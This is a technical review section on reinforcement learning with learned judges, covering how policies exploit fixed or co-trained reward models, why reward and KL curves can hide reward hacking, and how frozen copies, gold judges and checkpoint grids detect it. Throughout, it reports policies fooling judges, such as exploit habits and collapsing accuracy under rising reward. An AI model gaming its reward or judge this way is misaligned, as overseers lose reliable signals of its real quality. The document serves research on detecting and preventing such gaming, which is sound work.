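With a fixed judge, two runs can have almost the same reward and very different accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. With only 100 possible answers, they could calculate the model's exact probability of giving each one. The verifier accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. In the condition where all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, three learning rates brought the final reward within about 0.001 of the best achieved. Averaged over ten seeds, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose over the starting model by about 3 percentage points at the lowest of these rates and by 60 points at the next.

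*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that better record-keeping doesn't remove this ambiguity. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The proof assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. It compares a world where every accepted answer is correct with one that is identical except that some accepted answers are wrong. The verdicts are the same in both worlds, so the updates are too, and so is the training record, even if it contains every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient. An alarm computed from that record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds.

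This result concerns only guarantees. In practice, a developer can find the mistake by reading the train answer of 150 km, but that uses knowledge from outside the record. The proof also covers only a fixed verifier. It seems to extend to a live judge whose training labels all come from its own verdicts or the policy's votes, since training still never checks answers against the truth. It would not extend to a judge retrained on gold labels, because its updates would carry some information about the truth.

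Moya and colleagues also work out when reward can rise as correctness falls, which depends on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge accepted 36 correct and 12 wrong ones, so this share was 25%. If acceptance rises from 48% to 58%, the number of accepted correct answers falls below 36 once the wrong share passes 38%. An increase in the wrong share can lead to further increases because wrong answers then contribute more to the next update, although other parts of the update can outweigh this effect.

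### When the judge is retrained as well

If the judge stays fixed and the questions are comparable, any change in the reward curve comes from the answers. If the judge is retrained during the run, a change could come from the answers, the judge or both. The table below starts from the same example, with 40% accuracy, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, and shows four ways the run might continue.

| What happened | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Acceptance |
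|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 90% | 20% | 48% |
| Policy improved, judge's error rates unchanged | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Accuracy unchanged, judge fooled more often | 40% | 90% | 43% | 62% |
| Policy improved, judge became stricter | 60% | 75% | 8% | 48% |
| Policy got worse, judge fooled more often | 30% | 90% | 30% | 48% |

A rise to 62% can mean real progress or none, and a plateau at 48% can hide a large improvement or a decline.

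Some training methods hold the judge's performance near a chosen level. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator, a judge that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human-written references. The method updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't become too strong for the policy to learn from. When the policy becomes more human-like, its scores rise and the discriminator's accuracy drops. This triggers an update, which may lower the scores again. The average score could therefore stay flat while the policy keeps improving, because the threshold largely determines that average.

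A reward can also keep rising after it has stopped tracking anything useful, even while the judge is still being trained. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) reports such a case with market data instead of language. A critic was trained alongside the generator to distinguish real data from generated data. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random real example above a random fake) fell from about 0.62 to 0.51 by steps 20–25, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Up to then, the generated data had become more realistic, as far as the critic could measure. Afterwards, the AUC recovered to about 0.64 as the generated data became easier to identify, yet the generator's reward kept rising.

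When a judge outputs an unbounded number, its scale has no fixed meaning. Wahi notes that the gap between the judge's score and the true score changes with the judge's units or with a constant added to every score, so it is best to report both scores separately. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from a gold judge fell from 803 to 502. Because the two scales come from separate fits, only the opposite directions are informative, not the distance between 1,972 and 502. The paper describes this as a divergence from the gold judge and does not claim that human readers would have seen a decline.

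Each retraining of a reward model may shift its scale. If an update added 0.1 to every answer's score, the reward curve would jump, but GRPO's advantages would not change, so the policy's training would not change either.

Measuring the judge's TPR and FPR once and solving the identity for *a* does not recover accuracy from the acceptance rate, because the judge's error rates depend on whose answers it is grading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak generator but 83% from a stronger one. The same verifier wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest, so an easier batch of questions could raise the curve by itself. These figures compare different generators outside training, and according to the review,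 nobody had directly measured how much a policy's shifting outputs add to such errors during reinforcement learning.

### What divergence from the starting policy adds

Developers also commonly watch the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Many methods also subtract this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls the reward and KL curves the standard training dashboard and argues that it misses reward hacking because reward rises and KL stays within its limit. The argument is conceptual and not a new experiment, but other work supports it.

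KL measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move improved it. Wang and colleagues make this point about monitoring with KL, which adds up every change in probability regardless of meaning. A policy could adopt a flattering tone that the judge overrates with very little increase in KL. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar objection to KL penalties and early stopping, which limit how much reward a policy can gain whether or not that reward is earned.

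The mathematics of the penalty makes this precise. If training found the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, the new probability of each answer would be

new probability ∝ starting probability × e<sup>reward/β</sup>

Training multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose the starting policy gives the correct 160 km in 30% of samples and the wrong 150 km in 15%, and the judge accepts only these two answers. A weak penalty lets the policy drop almost all its rejected answers, which leaves about 67% for 160 and 33% for 150. A strong penalty leaves more of the rejected answers in place, but the ratio is still two to one. No setting of the penalty strength β therefore favours the correct answer over the accepted mistake.

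Real training departs from this ideal because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues found that the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell when the same mistake was accepted on few prompts, and could rise when it was accepted on most. Zhou's policy also departed from the ideal. Under the ideal, its accuracy should have risen somewhat along with acceptance, because correct and wrong accepted answers should both become more common as rejected answers disappear.

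For reward models with unbounded scores, the penalty can fail more severely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies "heavy-tailed" reward errors, where enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, if the starting policy gives an answer once in a million samples and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000, raising its probability to 1% adds 10 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. The paper proves that with such errors a policy can obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. However, the errors looked light-tailed in the actual reward models it measured, and in that case relaxing the penalty can yield real improvement. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 can't make enormous overestimates, so this danger doesn't apply to it.

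KL is still worth recording, since a sudden change is a reason to look at the outputs. In the coding experiment described earlier, a large KL accompanied the shrinking programs. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports a more mixed result from image generation with four reward models. Human experts judged that reward hacking began at step 200 and blamed one of the four, called HPS. The average HPS score had barely changed, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.253. KL did spike, from 9.2 to 20.0 for HPS, but it also more than doubled for the other three, so the spike couldn't be used to identify the reward at fault. By step 300, KL had dropped to between 5 and 6 for all four, though the hacking was still present. These figures come from 50 images for a single prompt at each step. In the trading model, KL just kept growing in every run through the point where reward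 and realism diverged.

A small KL between two policy checkpoints can also help reveal changes in a live judge, because it limits how much the answers can have changed. If an accept-or-reject judge stays fixed, Pinsker's inequality caps the change in its acceptance rate at √(KL/2), with KL in natural-log units and computed over whole answers. A KL of 0.02 gives a cap of 0.10, so if the reward on the same prompts rises by 0.25, changes in the judge must account for at least 0.15 of the rise, apart from sampling error. The cap soon becomes useless as answers get longer. A KL of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over 100 tokens, so the cap is 1 and rules nothing out.

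## When does updating the judge help rather than harm?

Updating a judge during training can fix its errors. Suppose the policy has learned to write the tidy 150 km answer to the train question, and an update then teaches the judge to catch the mistake in the middle. The judge now rejects answers it accepted a hundred steps earlier, and the reward falls. An alarm triggered by any change in the judge's verdicts would go off here too, and a developer who then restored the old judge would undo the repair. Building an alarm that can tell repairs from harmful changes requires some idea of what successful joint training looks like.

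### Updated judges compared with fixed ones

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared runs with a fixed judge to runs in which the judge kept learning. The policies were two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. The judge was a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that took the question, the policy's solution and the reference answer as input and returned a score between 0 and 1.

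With the fixed judge, the Qwen run collapsed near step 120. Its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell sharply. With the updated judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.6% to 58.1%.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. Hong and colleagues describe the training curves as falling from 58% to below 52%, but their results table gives a score of 29.7%, perhaps from a later point in the run. The table also gives this run an average of 38.9% over five benchmarks, but the five scores average 29.2%. There is little doubt about the collapse itself, because the Llama policy got worse with the fixed judge too, falling from 29.6% to 20.7% on MATH500. It is surprising that the policy could fool the fixed judge, since the judge was given the correct answer.

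Each update to the judge used a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. The method chose the correct one from the policy's current solutions that had been accepted by Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. On a benchmark of labelled solutions, Math-Verify accepted only 345 of 549 correct ones, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. A copy of the starting model produced the incorrect solution by rewriting the chosen one so that it ended in a wrong answer, and the method kept the rewrite only if Math-Verify rejected it. This second check is weaker than the first, because 204 of the 738 solutions that Math-Verify rejected on the benchmark were correct.

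The judge then learned to score the correct solution higher by minimizing

loss = −log σ(score of correct solution − score of incorrect solution)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. For the train question, the pair might be a sound solution that reaches 160 km and a near copy that ends in 150 km. The two probably share much of their layout and phrasing, so the judge can't reduce its loss much by rewarding style. That may be why the updates protected it. However, the wrong answers that the policy itself wrote never entered the pairs, so a trick that appears only in wrong answers could have survived. A useful control would have built all the pairs from the starting policy's solutions. It would have tested whether the judge had to follow the policy or just needed more practice with pairs like these.

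The updated judge's accuracy on the benchmark stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, and the fixed judge's was 89.4%. Yet only one of the two runs collapsed, so tracking the judge's accuracy on this stored test set would have given a developer no warning.

The experiment is good evidence that updating can rescue a learned judge, but it gives little reason to use one for this task. The Qwen policy averaged 57.5% over the five benchmarks when Math-Verify alone supplied the reward, and 58.0% with the updated judge.

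In *RL Tango*, a fixed verifier slowed learning but didn't cause a collapse. The comparison used a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, because a program can label every step of a solution. The verifier marks each step right or wrong, and the policy learns from a mixture of those marks and the answer key:

advantage = (1 − α) × advantage from answer key + α × advantage from step marks

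The weight α shrinks during training. With a fixed verifier, the policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps because the verifier's marks were inaccurate. It improved as α fell but finished behind a policy trained on the answer key alone. The policy did best when both models learned. The verifier also got better at judging individual solution steps as well as final verdicts, even though its training labels covered only the final verdict. When only the verifier learned, its progress soon levelled off.

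On competition mathematics, a larger version of the system averaged 46.1% over five benchmarks, against 37.0% for ordinary GRPO with the answer key. *RL Tango* thus shows that updating can keep a judge's feedback useful. In those runs, however, the weight on the verifier's feedback, α, started at 0.1 and decayed to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking. Because the policy had little to gain by fooling the verifier, the results are much weaker evidence about whether a judge stays accurate when its verdicts are the whole reward.

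The comparison in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* is harder to explain, because updating the judge helped even though no label came from outside the loop. In this comparison, the method uses the most common answer as the label when it makes up at least 60% of the sampled answers. Between 40% and 60%, that answer trains the policy but not the judge. Below 40%, the method relies on the judge's own verdicts and skips the question if the judge rejects every leading candidate. The method also penalizes the judge more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a correct one.

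When the experimenters stopped updating the judge, its error rate rose above 35% as the policy changed. When they updated the judge and the policy together, the error rate fell to what the paper calls a negligible level. It isn't clear whether the error rate was measured against true answers or majority votes. Only about 70% of the method's labels were correct by the end of training, which makes a near-zero error rate against true answers hard to believe. If the comparison was with majority votes, part of the fall would just be the judge learning to agree with the policy.

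Benchmark scores are better evidence here because they are graded against true answers. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, single-attempt accuracy was 7.8% before training, 9.8% after training with a fixed judge, and 18.2% after training with an updated one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the fixed judge and 47.0% with the updated one. So the updates helped the policy, even if the judge itself improved less than its error curve suggests.

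### What repeated rounds of retraining can repair

Developers can update the judge in rounds instead of at every step. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they retrain the reward model with new preference labels each round. The reward model stays fixed within a round, so the policy can still exploit it until the next retraining.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the policy, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human annotators, chose the better response in each pair. A much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from those choices and then supplied the reward for 6,000 steps of policy training. In the paper, "overoptimisation"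 means that the policy fits its reward model too closely, so that the reward no longer reflects what the gold model prefers.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL if each round began from the original policy. This was true even when the reward model trained only on the newest comparisons. The fourth reward model then had no more training data than the first, so the improvement probably came from labels on more recent outputs.

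Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. The gain could have come from covering every version of the policy or from having more data. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample drawn from all rounds but no larger than one round's data. It did only slightly better than the newest data alone, which suggests that most of the benefit came from quantity. Combining the old reward models worked less well than pooling the data. For models with 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or weights brought no clear gain over using the latest model. For models with 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling.

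The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model and training it against the new reward model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied. A new reward model can only reinforce good responses that the policy still produces. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steadier progress, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely still did not recover.

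A better judge may be of little use to a policy that has already adapted to a worse judge. If a check detects the problem late, the developer may have to restore an earlier policy as well as retrain the judge. Restoring the earlier policy discards any useful behaviour learned in the rounds since.

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design, and most methods gained little after the third. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the gold model and the trained reward models, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Even in later rounds, the distributions diverged again when the policy was far from its starting point. Average scores can hide this difference, particularly among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. The gold model in this experiment is also a learned model, so these results don't show whether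 a person would have preferred the final policy's responses.

### Repairs before and during a run

In the clearest case where retraining did not prevent reward hacking, the developers retrained the reward model once, before the run began. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply as a clinical counsellor. The original reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. Training against it alone raised the reward steadily, but the policy's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

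Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found. They made about 15,000 new pairs from replies generated during training and added them to roughly 30,000 original examples. The preferred reply in each pair showed none of the listed exploits and scored above the 75th percentile on the reward model. The other reply answered the same prompt but showed at least one exploit.

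The MindEval score of the policy trained against the new reward model also rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits were new. The original and retrained reward models had almost the same accuracy on a stored test set (78.5% and 78.6%), so this accuracy was again little help in predicting how either would hold up during training.

This result counts against the idea that fixing known exploits makes a reward model safe to freeze. It doesn't show that regular updates are useless, because the reward model was updated only once and then stayed fixed for the whole run. The new labels were also weaker than the original ones, because the old reward model helped choose the preferred replies, a language model identified the exploits, and no psychologist compared the pairs. If a highly scored reply contained a fault that hadn't yet been identified, retraining could have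 strengthened the reward for it.

The main method in the same work, called Dynalize, does change the reward during the run. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies along with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. Another language model then checks every reply against the list, and the policy receives

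reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Dynalize removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies trigger it. The policy trained with Dynalize finished with a MindEval score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 for the policy trained on the original reward model alone. Late in training, the Dynalize policy had a lower average score from the original reward model (0.92 against 1.00), even though its replies did better on the benchmark. Dynalize also improved results when Baldo and colleagues applied it to the retrained reward model.

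Dynalize keeps the reward model fixed, but its penalties follow the policy's current outputs, so the reward as a whole behaves like a live judge. This reward can only respond to habits that have already appeared. For example, "Okay" openings spread just as they had without penalties until the penalty list included them.

### Do outside labels mark the dividing line?

These results and two further cases help test the earlier suggestion that the source of the judge's training labels separates safe loops from risky ones. In one of these cases, *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge for agents that operate computer software. The judge decides whether an agent completed its task and can have another model inspect the software for missing evidence. Its training reward depended mainly on whether its verdict matched an outside label, produced by a program that checks the outcome.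 *VeriCUA* froze the judge before training the agent.

During the agent's training, the frozen judge agreed with the program 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a judge that had only been prompted. The frozen judge had earlier agreed with the program on 82.0% of stored attempts by five agents, one of which was the same model before this training. The two figures come from different attempts, but they show no sign of a large decline. The test was fairly mild because the agent changed only modestly, with the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rising from 43.9% to 47.1%.

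Overall agreement also doesn't show how often the judge accepted failed attempts. The trained judge's false-negative rate was 4.6%, against 10.0% for the prompted one. If every disagreement was either a false acceptance or a false rejection, the trained judge wrongly accepted at least 14.0% of all attempts, and the prompted judge at least 12.2%. These are only lower bounds, but the trained judge could have had the higher rate of false acceptances despite its better overall agreement.

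The other case comes from DeepSeek's own account, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), of a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof generator. A further check, called meta-verification, reduces how often the verifier reports flaws that don't exist. As proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek put more computing power into verification to label them without human annotation, and used the labels to improve the verifier.

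DeepSeek calls this a sustainable cycle and reports strong performance on competition mathematics. Those results are evidence that the generator became capable, but they don't show how often the verifier accepts a wrong proof. Meta-verification, as described, mainly addresses the opposite error, where a verifier finds fault with sound work.

| Study | When the judge changed | Source of labels for the change | Result |
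|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Every training step | Answer key, applied by a program | Stable, while the fixed judge's run collapsed |
| Wolf and colleagues | Between rounds | Gold reward model | Less overoptimisation, but some remained |
| *RL Tango* | Once per three policy updates | Answer key | Better than a fixed verifier |
| *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* | Throughout training | Majority votes and the judge's own verdicts | Better than a fixed verifier |
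| Baldo and colleagues, retrained reward model | Once, before the run | Old reward model and a language model | The policy found mostly new exploits |
| Baldo and colleagues, Dynalize | Penalties reviewed every five steps | Language models outside the loop | Better than the reward model alone |
| Wang and colleagues, *VeriCUA* | Only before policy training | Program that checks the outcome | No clear decline over a modest run |
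| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Alternating with the generator | Automatic labels for harder proofs | Strong competition results |

The hypothesis fits much of this evidence. In all three studies that updated the judge during training with an answer key or a gold model, results were better than with a fixed or first-round judge. The unprotected *Soft-SVeRL* run and Rentschler and Roberts's long self-judging run used no outside labels, and both ended badly.

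*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* is the main exception. A likely explanation is that labels can improve a judge whenever they are more accurate than its current verdicts and don't repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 65% of the policy's current answers, while the policy's majority answer is correct on 90% of the questions where its answers strongly agree. Training the judge on those majority answers should help, even though every label comes from the policy.

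This advantage can disappear as training continues, because a policy that settles on a wrong answer also makes it the majority label. The accuracy of an answer key doesn't depend on the policy. The experiment made one pass through 14,000 problems. A longer run might have ended differently, since Rentschler and Roberts saw the collapse they reported only after training well beyond the point where accuracy levelled off.

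Outside labels aren't always sufficient either, because their age matters as well as their source. Wolf and colleagues had a gold model label every comparison and still found overoptimisation after four rounds. The labels reflected the policy at the start of each round, and the policy then trained for thousands of steps before the next set arrived.

The comparison is also confounded, because outside information can enter a loop in several places. In *Cooper*, the judge reads the reference answer and also learns from labels based on it. In *RL Tango*, the policy gets reward directly from the answer key. The fixed judge in *Cooper* shows that giving a judge the reference answer isn't enough, but none of the studies in the table changed only the source of the judge's training labels. One way to isolate the effect of that source would be to repeat *Cooper* but select the correct examples using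 the judge's own verdicts instead of Math-Verify, while still giving the judge the reference answers. If that run also stayed stable, the benefit would probably come from the paired examples or from frequent updates, and outside labels would matter less than they now appear to.

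## What does re-scoring with a frozen judge reveal?

Suppose the reward rises halfway through a run in which both the policy and the judge are changing. A frozen copy of the judge, saved at the start, can grade the policy's current answers alongside the live judge. Both grade the same text, so if the live judge accepts the tidy but wrong 150 km answer to the train question and the frozen copy rejects it, the judge has changed. If both accept it, the judge hasn't changed on this answer, and the mistake goes unnoticed. The frozen copy has every blind spot the judge had when it was saved, so exposing those requires a gold judge or gold labels from outside the loop.

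### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge and frozen copy, on current answers | Answers | The judge has changed |
| Frozen copy, on early and current answers | Judge | The answers have changed in a way that affects verdicts |
| Live judge at different steps, on stored early answers | Answers | The judge has changed on the kind of answer the policy used to give |
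| Gold judge, on early and current answers | Gold judge | Quality has changed, as far as the gold judge can tell |

Only the last comparison is evidence of whether the answers got better or worse, while the others show where the change occurred. A judge that samples its reasoning can also give the same answer different grades, so it helps to measure that noise first by grading some answers twice with the frozen copy.

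Chen and Pan (2026) made most of these comparisons in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, using Scale-RAE, an image generator that can also assess images. The reward was how strongly the model answered "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. In five runs, the judge shared the weights that training was changing. In five others, the judge kept the starting weights while the policy trained in the same way. Three outside image-scoring models served as a gold panel.

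Before training, Chen and Pan built pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, then had the live judge rescore them at every checkpoint. The chance that the judge ranked the good image higher fell from 0.812 to 0.630. Since the images never changed, the drop must come from changes in the judge.

In all five runs with a frozen judge, the judge's scores rose while the panel's fell, and the policy lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts. It lost 9.4 points with the live judge. Exploiting a fixed judge was therefore enough to cause most of a loss this large, although the live judge had clearly deteriorated.

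As the policy moved away from its starting point, the frozen judge's rank correlation with the panel on current images dropped from 0.76 to 0.18. A frozen copy can still be a sound reference for detecting change long after its scores stop being a useful guide to quality. Chen and Pan also tried refreshing the frozen judge. They retrained it five times on current images, using its own verdicts as labels, and froze it again each time. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each refresh, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. A developer who refreshes a frozen copy this way should also keep the original, because the new copy may already contain the drift.

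### Where the gold-model design comes from

Researchers who study reward hacking need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs, but human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. Each smaller model then supplied the reward for a policy. The gold model scored the policy's outputs during training but did not directly contribute to the reward.

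The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

gold score = *d* (α − β log *d*), where *d* = √KL

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the runs. Quality peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where the derivative is zero, so with a smaller β the policy can move further from its starting point before quality declines. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

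To make the curves comparable, the experimenters shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one and rescaled the small models' scores.

The formula also predicts that retraining the reward model, so that *k* fresh models each cover an equal part of the distance, raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The prediction is probably a rough guide, since some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in a later experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi.

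Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their largest trained reward model had 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree. Taking the lowest score from five reward models, together with a small KL penalty, prevented the fall in gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

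This design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, although the gold model is itself learned. Gao and colleagues warned that findings from their setting might not transfer to real ones because reward models' errors are substantially correlated. The gold model also labels the data that trains the other judges, so it is less independent than an evaluator that plays no part in training.

### Gold judges in current work

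*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to open-ended requests, where no program can check the responses. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges also trained on the gold judge's written reasoning.

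Each trained judge then supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policy's responses to 1,000 test prompts. With judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score climbed towards 9 while the gold judge's score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold judge's score increased slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly.

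Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policy had learned to fool the gold judge too, so these curves alone are not enough to show that reasoning judges solved the problem. A variation on the experiment suggests one reason. When they trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the policies raised only the training score, and the gold score fell. The successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge closely, probably including some of its mistakes, which made the gold judge a weak check on them.

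Agreement on stored responses would not have predicted these results. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason but received grading criteria from the gold judge had an agreement score of 89.7 out of 100, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 89.3. Yet policies lost gold score when trained against the first judge and gained it when trained against the second.

The gold judge used to monitor a real run can be separate from the source of the training judge's labels. *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models for embodied reasoning, tracks the policy with a fixed judge because its training judge changes between iterations. The fixed judge compares each piece of reasoning with an expert-verified reference, while the training judge uses no references and learned from about 500,000 pairs scored by Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In a few comparison runs, the fixed judge also supplied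 the reward, so its score is not an outside check on those policies.

Using several outside judges adds fewer independent checks than there are judges. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine frontier judges provide only about two effective votes.

An outside judge can also change without the developer's involvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge with a newer version changed the ranking of the items it scored, which adjusting the scale cannot undo. It also cautions that a "pinned" version of a commercial model does not guarantee frozen weights. Storing an open-weight model locally avoids this problem.

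When that isn't possible, the developer can regularly have the judge score a fixed set of human-labeled answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to separate changes in a judge from changes in the product it monitors. The answers and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. With 200 stored items, the method detected a real version change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It would miss a change that affected only newer kinds of answers.

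### Scoring every policy with every judge

The comparisons above can be combined into a grid. The procedure needs saved checkpoints of both models and a source of gold labels:

1. Save the policy and the judge at the start (step 0) and at a later step *t*. Along with the judge's weights, save its prompt, grading criteria, sampling settings and acceptance threshold.
2. Have both policies answer the same questions, taken from a set that neither model has trained on.
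3. Use gold labels to pick out each policy's wrong answers.
4. Have both judges grade all the wrong answers, without information about which policy wrote them.
5. Record *A*(*i*, *j*), the share of policy *i*'s wrong answers that judge *j* accepts.

Every entry is an FPR. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Starting judge | Judge at step *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's wrong answers | *A*(0,0) = 30% | *A*(0,*t*) = 45% |
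| Step-*t* policy's wrong answers | *A*(*t*,0) = 40% | *A*(*t*,*t*) = 70% |

During training, the live judge's FPR on current answers rose from 30% to 70%. How much of this 40-point rise is attributed to each model depends on which one you replace first. Replacing the policy first raises the FPR from 30% to 40%, and then replacing the judge raises it to 70%, which attributes 10 points to the policy and 30 to the judge. Replacing the judge first raises the FPR from 30% to 45%, and then replacing the policy raises it to 70%, which attributes 15 points to the judge and 25 to the policy.

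The two answers differ because of the interaction, the part of the rise that neither change explains alone:

interaction = *A*(*t*,*t*) − *A*(*t*,0) − *A*(0,*t*) + *A*(0,0) = 70 − 40 − 45 + 30 = 15 points

The 40 points therefore consist of 10 from the new answers, 15 from the new judge, and 15 that appear only when the new judge grades the new answers. Updating the judge raised acceptance by 15 points on the old mistakes and by 30 on the new ones, as would be expected if the judge has become more likely to accept the particular mistakes the policy now makes. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points to the policy and 22.5 to the judge, but this hides the pattern because it splits the last 15 points equally between them.

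The calculation applies the standard two-factor decomposition from experimental design to policy and judge checkpoints. It is not a published finding about co-adaptation, although published work contains parts of it. Zhou applied the starting judge to later wrong answers, which provided *A*(0,0) and *A*(*t*,0). Chen and Pan's stored image pairs test the judge on fixed material, much as *A*(0,0) and *A*(0,*t*) do.

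Full grids of checkpoints have a precedent in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) ran a tournament between generators and discriminators from different points in training. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), one tournament used 20 saved checkpoints of each network from a single run. The tournament was meant to track progress, not to divide responsibility for errors. The average win rate stopped being informative when the experimenters left out matches between early generators and later discriminators, so comparing only models from the same step can lose a lot of information.

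*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to the interaction, but compares different models instead of checkpoints. Every model judged wrong answers from every other model and from itself, on questions about medical images. The analysis allowed for some judges being more lenient and some models' mistakes being more convincing. It then estimated how much the odds of acceptance changed when a model judged its own mistake. In the example above, the corresponding odds ratio is

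(0.70/0.30 × 0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.40/0.60 × 0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.83

The two versions can disagree, so both are worth calculating. For example, if the acceptance rates are *A*(0,0) = 10%, *A*(*t*,0) = 20%, *A*(0,*t*) = 50% and *A*(*t*,*t*) = 69%, the interaction is 9 percentage points but the odds ratio is about 1.

The interaction can be zero even when the judge has collapsed. Suppose the starting judge accepts 30% of both policies' wrong answers, and the later judge accepts every answer. The interaction is then 100 − 30 − 100 + 30 = 0. Detecting this failure requires all four acceptance rates in the grid. A matching grid for correct answers shows whether a stricter judge has also begun to reject good work.

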